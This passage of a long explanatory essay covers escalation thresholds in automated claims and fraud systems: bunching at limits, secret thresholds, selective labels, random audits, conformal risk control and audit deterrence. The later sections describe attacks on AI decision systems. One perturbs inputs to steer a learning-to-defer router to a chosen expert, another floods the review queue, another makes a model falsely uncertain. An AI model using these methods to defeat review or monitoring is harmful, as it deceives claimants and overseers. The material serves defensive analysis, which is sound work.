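Honest users adapt too. At T = 1, everyone who shifts deserves approval. These are the users between 0 and 1, who polish good claims to avoid a wait. The total amount of shifting is the same at every T from 0 to 1, so a wider band only moves the polishing from undeserving users to deserving ones. A cluster of cases at the threshold therefore shows that users know where it is, but not that they are cheating.

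K grows as it becomes easier for users to change how their cases look. If users can shift by 2, the operator must escalate half of all cases to prevent every wrong approval. If they can shift by 3, even the widest possible band wrongly approves a quarter of all cases. If they can shift by 4, escalation makes no difference.

### What the model leaves out

Alkarmi and colleagues also prove, more generally, that for any fixed classifier, escalating optimally never costs more than not escalating. This is almost true by definition, since the operator can always escalate nobody. They also prove that if higher scores go with better cases, an operator that expects manipulation should not escalate less because of it. When they added random noise to the true answers in simulations, the best T for strategic users stayed above the best T for truthful ones.

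The exact figures depend on the strong assumptions that there is one score, every user has the same K, and all users know T. Escalated users gain nothing in the model, so no user seeks human review. If reviewers sometimes approved weak cases, users below the band would have a reason to move up into it.

The operator also can't move the line between approval and refusal, which stays at zero. If it could, it would approve only users at 1 or above. Every deserving user can reach 1 and no undeserving user can, so there would be no errors and no reviews. But if some deserving people couldn't or wouldn't polish their claims, the system would refuse them. Escalation gives those people a review, which is a better argument for it than the model's arithmetic.

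In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) draw on psychology research to argue that real users don't always calculate as fully rational models assume. Some forgo a change that would benefit them because the effort seems larger than the gain, while others change more than they need to. The paper shows that a rule built to resist fully rational users can refuse qualified people when the expected gaming doesn't happen.

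In the worked example, setting T at 1 escalates half of all cases for no benefit if nobody shifts. If only some users shift and a review costs a tenth as much as an error, T = 1 is the best choice only when more than 20% of users shift. If fewer than a sixth do, the operator should escalate no cases. An operator should therefore measure how much gaming there is before paying to prevent it.

### Cases that pile up below a limit

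When cases cluster at a cutoff, economists call it bunching. They measure it by estimating how many cases would be there without the cutoff, often by fitting a smooth curve to cases further away, and subtracting that estimate from the actual count.

The largest recent example comes from Colombia, where public bodies can use a quick purchasing procedure, with a five-day invitation to bid, for purchases below a certain estimated value. In *Discretion at the Margin*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) found 49,631 more purchases just below this limit than a smooth distribution would predict. The excess made up 86% of all purchases in the last 5% below the limit, so there were about 58,000 purchases in that range instead of the expected 8,000 or so.

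The limit rises every January with the minimum wage, and the cluster moved with it. For the smallest bodies, the limit went from 36.4 million pesos in 2024 to 39.9 million in 2025. When the researchers tested the previous year's limit instead, the excess disappeared. Officials' preference for round numbers could produce a similar cluster, but it wouldn't be expected to follow the limit from year to year.

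A second, higher limit determines when a body must hold an open tender. Purchases that officials kept just below it attracted an average of 3.5 bidders and a discount of 4.6%, compared with 7.0 bidders and 8.7% just above it. Some of this gap may reflect different kinds of purchase. It is more telling that 46.2% of the purchases kept just below the limit ended up above it, because the law lets officials enlarge a contract by up to half after the award. An insurer that scores a claim when it arrives but lets the clinic add items later has the same weakness, and should also score the final amount.

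People also change when they act. Colombia bans awarding contracts without competition for about four months before a presidential election. These contracts rose by 209% in the two weeks before the ban and fell by 95% during it. An insurer that announces a stricter limit from the first of next month can expect a rush before that date.

The officials steering here write down the estimate themselves and can read the limit in the law. Claimants often have less control over their figures and know less about the limit. A public limit doesn't always produce bunching either. *Adults in the room?* (2023) looked for bunching among small firms just below the revenue limit for skipping an audit and found none. Bunching depends on how much people gain from being below the limit and how easily they can change the number.

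### A secret limit at a Danish bank

Banks offer a test of whether secrecy helps, because they use both public and secret thresholds. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and criminals responded to this public limit by splitting large deposits into smaller ones, a practice called smurfing. Congress outlawed it in 1986. Banks now also set their own confidential limits, and a transaction that exceeds one can trigger an alert for staff to review.

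In *Searching for Smurfs*, Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2023) examined about 300,000 transactions from 2019 at Spar Nord, a Danish bank, and found no bunching below two such limits. When the bank retired one of the limits, the pattern of transactions didn't change detectably, as one would expect if customers had never known about it. In simulations, the method reliably detected smurfing when it affected 0.5% of transactions, and sometimes when it affected 0.1%.

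This is good evidence that those two limits had not leaked widely. But as Jensen and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that the bank's controls work. Launderers who keep every transaction far below any plausible limit would not create a cluster just under it. The bank also has an advantage over insurers because a customer usually sees no sign that a transfer has raised an alert, while a claimant notices a week's delay.

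### Scoring linked cases together

Splitting a request into smaller ones avoids escalation only if the system evaluates each piece separately. If an insurer pays bills under $500 without review, a $1,200 bill split into three $400 bills avoids review. The insurer can prevent this by applying the threshold to the total of all bills for the same patient and treatment.

*An engine to simulate insurance fraud network data* (2023) includes typical rules for flagging car insurance claims. One flags a claim when the policyholder's claims add up to more than twice the value of the car, and another flags a claim made within a year of the previous one. Claims that no rule flags are labeled "uninvestigated", and the insurer should not treat them as honest when it later trains a model on them.

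A group can also divide a fraud so that each member stays under the threshold. *FraudAuditor* (2023) describes health insurance auditors looking for patients who sell their subsidised drugs. The auditors typically start with patients whose costs exceed a figure such as 10,000 yuan, then judge linked patients by the size of the group and its total claims. If they only ever did this, they would miss a group whose members each stayed under that figure, so the linking should come before the cost filter. Linking can also cast suspicion on innocent patients, because people with chronic illnesses make many similar claims and families use the same clinic. The auditors therefore check a suspicious group's visits before drawing conclusions.

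Users can also misstate which category a case belongs to. *Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026) analyses a tax authority that sorts firms into classes and audits those whose reported profit falls below a cutoff for their class. In theory, firms report profits exactly at the cutoff. They would also misstate the data used for sorting unless the authority verifies it. An insurer that reviews one type of treatment but pays another automatically should likewise verify the treatment code before checking the amount.

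### Evidence that never existed

A claimant can also fabricate the evidence. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *Aviva stops 'record levels of claims fraud' as AI is abused* that the British insurer said it stopped record levels of claims fraud in 2025 as fraudsters made more use of AI-generated images and documents. The record could reflect better detection rather than more fraud, and it doesn't show how much fraud Aviva missed.

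Controlled tests are more informative about whether anyone can tell. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, paired 200 genuine photographs of things like dented cars, spoiled food and receipts with 1,200 AI-made versions from six image generators. They showed 20 pictures each to 136 people without forensic training, and all of the pictures to four AI models:

| | People | AI models (average) |
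|---|---|---|
| Genuine photos rejected | 35.8% | 0% |
| Fakes accepted | 34.6% | 55.9% |
| Fakes accepted, hardest generator | 51.5% | 94.1% |

People did worst on genuine receipts, rejecting 51.3% of them. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) found that 165 people were right only 54% of the time in a simpler test.

These results undermine the assumption that a doubtful photograph should go to a person. If 20 photographs in 1,000 are fake, people with these error rates would catch 13 of the fakes and reject 351 genuine photographs. The AI models would catch about 9 fakes and reject no genuine photographs. The participants knew that some pictures might be fake, and half the pictures were, so they were probably more suspicious than an examiner working through ordinary claims. The AI models are also about a year old. Newer models may detect more fakes, but fakes from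 newer generators may be harder to detect.

The AI models' stated confidence was a misleading guide to which photographs to escalate, because all four models were less accurate when they reported more confidence. People were more accurate when they were more confident, and they were right 82% of the time when they were certain. But they were right on 72% of the fastest fifth of their answers and only 61% of the slowest fifth, probably because they spent longer on pictures they couldn't figure out.

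Tan and colleagues recommend combining trained reviewers, AI screening and records of where an image came from. This makes sense because people and models mostly misjudged different images. For an expensive claim, an insurer can also inspect the damaged object, which a better image generator can't change.

Suspicion can harm honest claimants. O’Hanlon (2026) reports in *Woodgate & Clark’s Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off* that Sarah Durkin, who directs investigations at the claims firm Woodgate & Clark, worries that people are dismissing genuine footage as AI. That is one investigator's concern, but the rejected receipts support it.

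### Coded language

People on social media use substitutes for words they expect software to catch, a habit known as algospeak. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested the trade-off between evading detection and being understood on seven language models, using 700 examples of COVID-19 misinformation at five levels of disguise. The more heavily a term was disguised, the less often the models detected it, but they also understood it less often.

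If human readers behave the same way, this limits how heavily a user can disguise a post, because one that no software can read will also lose part of its audience. The limit is weaker inside a group that already shares the code. The study used models in place of readers and invented examples, so it can't show how often coded posts escape detection on a real platform. It does suggest that reviewers should focus on moderately disguised posts, which the public can still follow but the software may miss. Members of the community that uses the code could help the reviewers.

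### Choosing the human, or burying the humans

Whether a user gains from reaching a human depends on whether the human is more lenient than the AI. In the study by Tan and colleagues, people were stricter than the AI models towards both fake and genuine photographs, so an honest claimant would have done better with the AI. In other settings, people may be more lenient. The patent examiners in the study that Naito cites granted more patents when they had less time, so a weak application would do best with a hurried examiner.

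A user may also want one particular reviewer. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, give the example of a medical system that pays specialists per case, where an attacker steers cases to a partner. They tested how easily small changes to an input could mislead the router, the part of the system that sends each case to a model or an expert. They then trained a second router to withstand such changes. These are the shares of pictures that each system classified correctly:

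| | Ordinary router | Robust router |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Manipulated to cause any wrong routing | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Manipulated to reach the weakest expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

Robust training lowers performance by 5.8 points when nobody manipulates the inputs. On these figures, the benefit outweighs that loss once about 15% of inputs carry the general attack, or about 10% carry the one aimed at the weakest expert. In a second test, on finding objects in photographs, the loss was only half a point and the break-even share was about 2%. The share of inputs that carry an attack is not fixed, because users who find a weak router will tell others.

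The experts in these tests were simulated. The attacks also used the router's own calculations, which an ordinary claimant can't see, so the ordinary router would probably resist steering better in practice than the table suggests. A cheaper defence is to choose reviewers at random from those qualified and not pay them per case.

Montreuil and colleagues also name overloading as a threat, but they measured accuracy, not waiting times. Overloading could work against the insurer if the threshold adjusts to the length of the queue, because a modest surge would then let doubtful claims through without review. Anyone with such claims has a reason to fill the queue. Adjusting the threshold makes sense when a storm causes the surge, but it is risky when people create one deliberately. The insurer should check whether a surge comes from a few sources and, if so, make those sources wait instead of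 lowering the threshold for everyone.

### Should the line be secret?

In the model of Alkarmi and colleagues, complete secrecy would be ideal if it stopped users from adapting, because the system would then never err. In practice, users who can't see the current rule may respond to an old one. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies users who know only past rules and aim at a weighted average of them.

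Hiding the rule can provably multiply the operator's mistakes. The operator adjusts its rule after a mistake, but users keep aiming at the old one, so the operator learns less from the next cases about what works. Sometimes the number of mistakes is multiplied by a factor that grows with how long users remember old rules. If each rule counts 90% as much as the one that replaced it, that factor is on the order of ten. In other settings, the factor grows with the number of different people who can make themselves look the same.

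Suppose the operator in the earlier model widens T from 0.5 to 1 without telling users, who still believe it is 0.5. Users between −0.5 and 0.5 shift to 0.5, which is inside the new band. Users between 0.5 and 1 see no need to shift, so they land in the band too. The system now escalates 50% of cases, compared with 25% if everyone knew the new threshold, and all of the extra cases deserve approval.

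Shao and colleagues' result is a worst case. It assumes that some rule would classify everyone correctly even if users knew it, and that the operator learns the right answer after every case. An insurer does not. The result shows that secrecy can backfire, not that it usually does. The Danish bank's example suggests that secrecy can last where outcomes reveal little.

A threshold that only some users know is less fair than one that everyone or no one knows. With T at 0.5, a user who knows the threshold and has a true merit of −0.4 gets immediate approval, while a user who doesn't know it and has a merit of 0.4 waits for a reviewer. Large clinics, frequent advertisers and organised fraudsters are likely to know the threshold, while a patient with one claim in ten years is likely not to. Secrecy also makes it harder for the patient to find out why her claim is late, or to notice that the insurer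 has changed its rule.

An operator can explain which documents support a claim, which kinds of case always go to a person, and how to request human review, all without revealing the escalation threshold. This is the information honest users need most, and it helps a fraudster far less than the exact threshold would. The operator should keep the threshold and the signs of forgery it checks for confidential, but assume that they will leak.

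Randomising which cases are reviewed makes a leaked threshold less useful. With a sharp limit of $500, cutting a bill from $520 to $499 lowers the chance of review from 100% to zero. If the chance instead rises steadily from zero at $300 to 100% at $700, the same cut lowers it only from 55% to 50%, so users have little reason to keep bills just under $500. If bills are spread evenly over that range, the number of reviews stays the same, and the average bill under review falls only from $600 to about $567. Random audits of automated cases also deter misreporting, at least where lying carries a penalty. In the model in *Combatting Fraud in Artificial Currency Based Government Benefits Programs* (2024), users misreport less often when the fine is higher.

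With randomising, two people with identical bills may wait for different lengths of time. That is easier to defend when the wait is a few days than when a patient can't start treatment until the insurer decides. For urgent care, a known threshold based on verified information is fairer, even though some people will tailor their claims to fall just on the right side of it.

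## How can anyone tell that the threshold has gone wrong?

A lowered threshold, an overconfident model and users who make weak claims look strong all cause more errors in the cases that the system settles without human review.

### Why the errors stay hidden

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their main example is bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases the defendant. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) describes the same gap at a company that made small loans. When loan officers had accepted an applicant whom an AI system would have refused, the company could check whether that person repaid. It couldn't do this for applicants whom the officers had refused and the AI would have accepted, because they never received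 a loan.

An insurer's evidence is one-sided in a similar way. If its threshold is 0.90, examiners have already reviewed the claims at 0.80 and found the system wrong on 20% of them, so the insurer can work out what would happen if it lowered the threshold to 0.70. Nobody has reviewed the claims at 0.93, so it can't do the same for raising the threshold to 0.95. Once it lowers the threshold to 0.70, examiners stop reviewing the claims at 0.80 too, and the insurer loses the evidence it would need to reverse the decision.

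Complaints reveal only some of the errors. Suppose every error wrongs a claimant and one wronged claimant in ten complains. If the threshold falls to 0.60, the system settles all 10,000 claims and makes 750 errors, but the insurer receives only 75 complaints. If the insurer treated the number of complaints as the number of errors, it would report an error rate of 0.75%, when the true rate is 7.5% and even the honest threshold gives 2.5%.

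Complaints would still have risen from 20 to 75, and somebody watching the trend might notice. But the trend tracks errors only if people keep complaining at the same rate. If the insurer made its appeal form harder to find and only one wronged claimant in 37 complained, the 750 errors would produce the same 20 complaints as before. Patients appealed only 18% of the skilled nursing refusals that the Inspector General examined, and people rarely complain when the insurer pays a bill it should have refused.

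Statistical methods can recover some of the missing answers. Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge, because that judge's cases have the most known outcomes. It removes the defendants whom the algorithm rates as riskiest until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge, then compares the failures. An insurer could create the same kind of variation by applying a threshold of 0.95 to a random tenth of its claims. Examiners would then review 200 claims at 0.93 and find about 14 errors. The reviews would cost $4,000, and the corrections would save $2,800.

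Without some variety of this kind, researchers can conclude little about the unlabelled cases. D'Amour explains that if they assume nothing about those cases, they have to allow for all of them being good or all being bad. A common remedy gives extra weight to labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) objects that this requires every case to have a reasonable chance of getting a label, which isn't true when experts reliably treat some cases the same way. A fixed threshold is the extreme case of this problem, because a claim at 0.99 has no chance of review. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also needs an overlap assumption of this kind to get exact answers. A random audit makes the assumption true by giving every automated claim a known chance of review.

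### What a random audit adds

Suppose the insurer picks 300 automated claims at random each month and has examiners decide them again from scratch. It should expect 7.5 errors among them at the honest threshold, and 22.5 after the threshold has fallen to 0.60. If it raises an alarm at 14 or more errors, it will get a false alarm in about 2% of months at the honest threshold and miss the problem in about 2% of months at 0.60.

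The 300 audits cost $6,000 a month. At the honest threshold, correcting the errors they find saves about $1,500, so the net cost is $4,500 a month, or $54,000 a year. If undetected, the fall from 0.90 to 0.60 costs $70,000 in one month, which is more than the net cost of a year of audits.

Examiners should make these decisions without seeing the system's answer. If they accept half of its mistakes because they trust it, they will count only about 11 of the 22.5 errors, too few to trigger the alarm.

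A smaller change is harder to detect. At a threshold of 0.70, the overall error rate is 4.4%, and the same audit raises the alarm in fewer than half of all months. This is because most of the 300 audited claims score 0.99, and such claims are nearly always right and would be automated under any sensible threshold.

### Auditing near the line

The cost rule limits the marginal error rate, so the insurer should look mainly at the claims just above the threshold. No more than r/w of those should be wrong, which is 10% here. If exactly 10% were wrong, 100 audits would turn up 16 or more errors only 4% of the time, so 16 errors are good evidence that the threshold is too low. The table compares 300 audits spread evenly with 100 audits in the lowest automated group:

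| | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, all automated claims | 2.5% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| Errors expected in 300 even audits | 7.5 | 13.3 | 22.5 |
| Chance of an alarm (14 or more) | 2% | 46% | 98% |
| Error rate, lowest automated group | 7% | 20% | 35% |
| Errors expected in 100 audits there | 7 | 20 | 35 |
| Chance of an alarm (16 or more) | 0.2% | 87% | nearly 100% |

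The audit near the threshold uses a third of the reviews, catches the smaller change almost twice as often, and gives fewer false alarms. It also recovers more of its cost. Each audit of a claim at 0.65 costs $20 and prevents an average of $70 of harm.

The group of claims being audited has to be narrow. Suppose the model becomes overconfident and now gives a score of 0.92 to the claims it used to score at 0.80. If the insurer audits everything between 0.90 and 0.95, it mixes those 1,000 claims with the 2,000 claims at 0.93 and finds an error rate of 11.3%, which 100 audits can't reliably distinguish from 10%. If it audits only claims between 0.90 and 0.925, it finds an error rate of 20%. But a narrower group contains fewer claims, so a small insurer may need several months to collect enough audits.

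The insurer should keep some audits for the rest of its automated claims, because a model can fail where it is most confident. It then has to weight each group's error rate by that group's share of the claims. Suppose that, with the threshold at 0.60, it audits 100 claims from the lowest group and 200 from the other 9,000. It should find about 44 errors, or 14.6% of the 300, which is nearly twice the true rate of 7.5%. The lowest group makes up a tenth of the claims, so the correct estimate is 0.1 × 35% + 0.9 × 4.4%, or 7.5%. The same correction lets an insurer audit suspicious claims more often, as long as every claim could be selected and the insurer records each claim's chance of selection.

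The insurer can check for a threshold that is too high without extra audits, because examiners already review the claims just below it. The system's suggestion should be wrong on at least 10% of those claims. If it is wrong on only 7%, the insurer is paying for reviews that aren't worth their cost.

This check can also catch deliberate abuse. Rabanser shows that someone can deny people service by making a model falsely uncertain about chosen cases while keeping it accurate overall. He proposes comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy and using cryptography to prove that the checked model is the one in use. For an insurer, the sign would be a group of claims that the system keeps escalating even though its suggestions for them are nearly always right.

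### How much do clean audits prove?

An insurer that finds no errors in n random audits can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. This follows because, if the true rate is q, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nq) and falls to 5% when nq is about 3.

Thirty clean audits are just enough to show that the marginal error rate is below 10%. The insurer would need 3,000 to show that a rate is below 0.1%. A monthly sample of ten clean audits is consistent with an error rate of almost 30%.

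At an honest threshold, though, the audit will usually find an error. The claims at 0.93 are wrong 7% of the time, so 30 audits of them would all be clean only about 11% of the time. To have an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that this error rate is below 10%, the insurer would need more than 500 audits, far more than it would need to detect a badly wrong threshold.

### Guaranteeing an error rate

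Some methods promise in advance that selective risk will stay below a target. The algorithm of Geifman and El-Yaniv takes a trained model and a random sample of cases with known answers, and then works as follows:

1. Sort the sample by the model's confidence.
2. Try a threshold in the middle and count the errors among the cases above it.
3. Calculate the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few errors.
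4. If that figure is below the target, try a lower threshold. Otherwise try a higher one. Halve the remaining range each time.

Each attempt is another chance to be misled by luck, so the algorithm divides the permitted risk of failure among the attempts. With 1,000 labelled claims, it makes ten attempts. If the insurer accepts a 5% risk that the promise is false, each attempt is allowed a 0.5% risk.

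Suppose the insurer sets a target error rate of 5%, and its sample matches the true error rates. At a threshold of 0.90, the system decides 800 of the 1,000 claims and gets 20 wrong, or 2.5%. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 4.3%, so this threshold passes. At 0.70, it decides 900 and gets 40 wrong. That is 4.4%, which is below the target, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6.5%, so this threshold fails and the algorithm selects 0.90.

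The method works well on standard tests. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to a model that sorts small pictures into ten classes and is right 93.5% of the time. They set a guaranteed error rate of at most 1% and allowed a 0.1% chance that the guarantee was false. The model still decided 78.6% of new pictures and got 0.92% of those wrong.

But the guarantee has the same weakness as any target for selective risk. With 20,000 labelled claims instead of 1,000, the plausible maximum at 0.70 falls to 4.9%. The algorithm would then choose 0.70, which is too low by the cost rule. An insurer that uses this method should still audit claims near the threshold.

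### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a simpler guarantee for any loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. One such loss is 1 when the system decides a claim alone and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise, because raising the threshold can remove such errors but never add them.

The insurer takes n labelled claims and chooses the lowest threshold at which

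(errors + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the largest acceptable share of all claims, including escalated ones, that the system decides wrongly. With 999 labelled claims and α at 2.5%, the threshold may leave up to 24 errors. At 0.90 there are about 20 and at 0.70 about 40, so the insurer would choose 0.90.

The extra 1 in the formula counts the next claim as an error, so the average error over all 1,000 claims, including that one, is at most α. If the claims are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, the next claim is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its expected error is also at most α. The proof makes no other assumption about the claims or the model. However, the guarantee applies to the average over many possible samples, so an unlucky sample can still lead to a threshold with a higher error rate.

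Selective risk doesn't fit this method, because it divides the errors by the number of automated cases. If 5 out of 100 automated decisions are wrong and the insurer escalates one of the 95 correct ones, the rate rises from 5% to 5.05%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can fail by almost any amount when a loss can rise as well as fall.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the guarantee to selective risk. He gives a wrong automated decision a loss of 1, a correct one 0 and an escalation α. Keeping the average at or below α then keeps selective risk at or below α. The price is a margin that depends on how stable the chosen threshold is. Rank the claims by confidence and let K be the most places the threshold moves when the insurer removes any single claim. The margin is

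2 × max(α, 1 − α) × (average K)/(n + 1).

With a 5% target, 999 labelled claims and an average K of 5, the margin is 0.95 percentage points, so the guaranteed upper limit on the error rate is just under 6%. K should be small when confidence separates good decisions from bad ones, but it can be large when the error rate stays close to the target over a long stretch of the ranking, because one claim can then move the threshold a long way.

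### When new cases differ from old ones

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the labelled sample. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), Salem, Pontes and colleagues tested what happens when future cases differ. Three small language models answered school science questions, and the researchers set one threshold for each model, using a confidence bound similar to Geifman and El-Yaniv's. They aimed for an error rate of at most 10%, with a 5% chance of failure.

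They then raised the share of hard questions from a third to a half. These are the proportions of 500 trials in which the error rate exceeded 10%:

| | Same mix | More hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 32% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 15% |

The failures in the first column already exceed 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small sample of about 586 labelled questions. Their method also tries up to 100 thresholds without dividing the permitted risk among them, and chance variation in the test questions may add more failures.

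For the second column, they defined a hard question as one on which the model itself had low confidence, which could exaggerate the effect. When they used a different model to define difficulty, the failure rates were still 31% to 39%. Setting a separate threshold for each level of difficulty mostly solved the problem, but it needs labelled cases at each level. Their own method, which combines thresholds for groups and subgroups, had no failures with Qwen3-4B on the original mix, but it cut the share of questions the model answered from 85% to 48%.

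Changing the prompt's wording was worse for the threshold than changing the questions. When Qwen3-4B was prompted to reason before answering but the old threshold was kept, 20.3% of its answers were wrong. Resetting the threshold with new labelled examples cut this to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. An insurer that edits its prompt should therefore discard the old threshold, and it will need more than a handful of labelled examples to set a new one. In another test, 25 labelled questions from a new dataset were too few to certify any threshold. The rule of three predicts this, since even 25 answers with no errors leave room for an error rate of about 12%.

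If only the mix of cases has changed, statisticians can reweight the old sample to match the new one. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studied whether an operator can then promise both a maximum error rate and a minimum coverage, the share of cases handled without escalation. A system can meet any error limit by escalating nearly everything, but when it must also meet a coverage minimum, there may be no threshold that satisfies both. In that case, the honest response is to refuse to certify. Near the limit of what is possible, halving the remaining margin roughly quadruples the number of labelled cases required.

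Their method certified 583 of 1,024 simulated settings when it was given the exact change in the mix, but only 8 when it had to estimate the change. None of its certifications was wrong. A cruder method that treated the estimates as exact had statistically significant failures in 662 settings. On a real question-answering task that moved to news articles, the careful method certified nothing. A manager who demands 90% coverage and a 5% error rate after a change in business may be asking for something nobody can responsibly promise.

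Reweighting can't correct for strategic users, because it assumes that claims that look the same are as likely to be valid as before. That may be true after a storm brings in more claims for water damage. But if clinics learn to write weak claims in the language of strong ones, a claim identical to last year's is now more likely to be bad, which is why Wang and Rachev include adversarial activity among the causes of drift. Detecting this change requires new answers, because the claims themselves look the same.

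### How fresh does the evidence have to be?

Even new answers are about past decisions, because a bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent weeks after approving it. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves that no record of past outcomes can guarantee today's error rate without an assumption about how fast that rate can change. Imagine two banks with identical records up to now. Today the first approves only honest payments and the second only fraudulent ones. The outcomes haven't arrived yet, so the records can't be used to tell the banks apart.

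Deng therefore has the bank state a maximum rate of change before it sees the audit results. The system may approve a group of payments automatically only if

highest plausible error rate + (assumed change per period × average age of the audits) ≤ limit.

Anything that fails this test goes to a person. On one day in a set of online payments, the bank had 6,643 audits, on average 15 days old, with 85 errors. The highest plausible error rate was 1.906%, below the limit of 2%. With no allowance for a change in the error rate since the audits, the system could approve 2,777 payments by itself, and 1.48% of them later turned out to be fraudulent. If the bank had assumed that the error rate could rise by even 0.007 percentage points a day, this group would have failed.

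Audits also use up the staff time that automation is meant to save. When results took three days to arrive, auditing 5% of online payments left people reviewing 27.0% of all payments, because the bank lacked the evidence to automate more. Auditing 10% reduced this to 23.2%, but auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%, because the audits themselves filled the working day. The best audit rate differed between datasets, so an organisation should work out its own.

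Deng tested the rule on four sets of data. The table shows the share of cases that the system could settle alone, depending on how much change per period the bank allowed for:

| | Online payments | Card payments | Bitcoin transfers | Account applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share that were fraudulent | 3.7% | 0.15% | 6.3% | 1.3% |
| Limit for automatic approval | 2% | 0.1% | 2% | 2% |
| Automated, no change allowed for | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% | 99.3% |
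| Automated, change of 1% of the limit | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% | 99.3% |
| Automated, change of 10% of the limit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.2% |

The safeguard failed its test on the account applications, an artificial dataset modelled on real applications. Deng had specified beforehand that an allowance of 10% a month should send every application to a person in all ten runs, but in every run the system kept approving almost everyone. The audits were only a month old, so the allowance added 0.2 percentage points. Deng concludes that no single allowance can work as a trigger in every case, because its effect depends on the age and amount of the evidence.

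The first two rows of the table suggest another reason. In the other three datasets, fraud was more common than the limit allowed, so the system had to pick out the safer cases. Only 1.3% of the account applications were fraudulent, already below the 2% limit, so the system could have stayed within it by approving every application without checking any.

The allowance for change is a judgement that the data can't settle. In Deng's simulations of unsafe systems, when the allowance was half the true rate of change, the rule wrongly approved automation up to 61% of the time, compared with about 4% when it was set correctly. Setting it 50% too high almost eliminated wrongful approvals, but the rule then authorised only 1.2% of safe systems, compared with 29.5% at the correct setting. An organisation under cost pressure will be tempted to set the allowance low, because that gets more automation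 approved.

A limit on the number of errors can also fail to account for their size. Among automatically approved card payments, fraud made up about three times as large a share of the money as of the payments. An insurer should therefore audit large claims more often, or measure harm in money. The study shows that the method can work on realistic data, but Deng simulated the audits and the delays, so it does not show how the method would perform with real reviewers and with fraudsters who respond to it.

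### Audits that deter

People behave differently if they expect an audit. Economists have studied this since 1979, when Robert Townsend analysed contracts in which one party knows the truth and the other must pay to check it. Under a fixed rule, the second party checks every report on one side of a line and none on the other, much like an escalation threshold. In 1989 Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed that random checks can do better, because the possibility of an audit is enough to keep people honest. In their model, it also helps to reward people whose reports prove truthful when audited.

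Suppose a clinic can inflate a bill by $100. If an audit catches it, it loses the $100 and pays a penalty of $400. Let a be the chance of an audit. Cheating doesn't pay when the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain:

a × 400 > (1 − a) × 100,

which is when a is above 20%. In general, with a gain g and a penalty F, the chance of an audit must exceed g/(g + F). A penalty of $1,900 would lower it to 5%. With no penalty beyond repaying the money, the insurer would have to audit every bill. If auditors spot only half of the inflated bills, the chance of an audit has to double.

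A sample large enough to measure errors well may still be too small to deter fraud. Auditing 300 of 8,000 automated claims gives each a 3.75% chance of review, so inflating a bill by $100 is profitable on average unless the penalty for getting caught is above about $2,570. An insurer can deter more fraud with the same number of audits by concentrating them on bills that are easy to inflate.

Auditors make mistakes, so rare audits with heavy penalties can harm honest claimants, even if they seem the cheapest option. In the photograph test by Tan and colleagues, people rejected 36% of genuine pictures. If an insurer audited 5% of claims with the same error rate and charged $1,900 for each rejection, an honest claimant would lose an average of $34 per claim. Heavy penalties are acceptable only where the evidence is reliable and the claimant can appeal.

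### Why good audits get cut

Audits that deter cheating find very little. Suppose 1,000 of the insurer's automated bills each month come from clinics that would cheat if it were profitable. The insurer audits slightly more than 20% of these bills, at $20 each, and the clinics stay honest. It spends about $4,000 a month and catches nobody, so a manager looking for savings will think the audit team produces nothing.

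If the manager cuts the audit rate to 5%, the insurer saves $3,000 a month. A clinic that inflates a bill by $100 can now expect to gain $95 and lose only $20 in penalties. Once the clinics notice, they inflate all 1,000 bills, the audits catch 50, and the insurer overpays $95,000 on the rest.

In a 1996 article on insurance fraud, Pierre Picard analysed what happens when an insurer can't commit itself to auditing in advance. It audits only if an audit is worth its cost at the time, and clinics know this. Suppose the insurer recovers the $100 from each inflated bill it catches, while the penalty goes to the state. A $20 audit then pays for itself only if at least 20% of bills are inflated. If fewer are, the insurer stops auditing and cheating rises. If more are, it audits everything and cheating falls. The two sides settle where 20% of bills are inflated and the insurer audits 20% of them:

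| | Insurer commits to audits | Insurer decides as it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Bills audited | just over 200 | 200 |
| Cost of audits | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Inflated bills | 0 | 200 |
| Inflated bills caught | 0 | 40 |
| Overpayments left | $0 | $16,000 |

The insurer spends the same on audits with or without the commitment. Without it, the audit team catches 40 cheats a month and looks productive, but the clinics keep $16,000. Ranking audit programmes by how much fraud they find would therefore favour the worse one.

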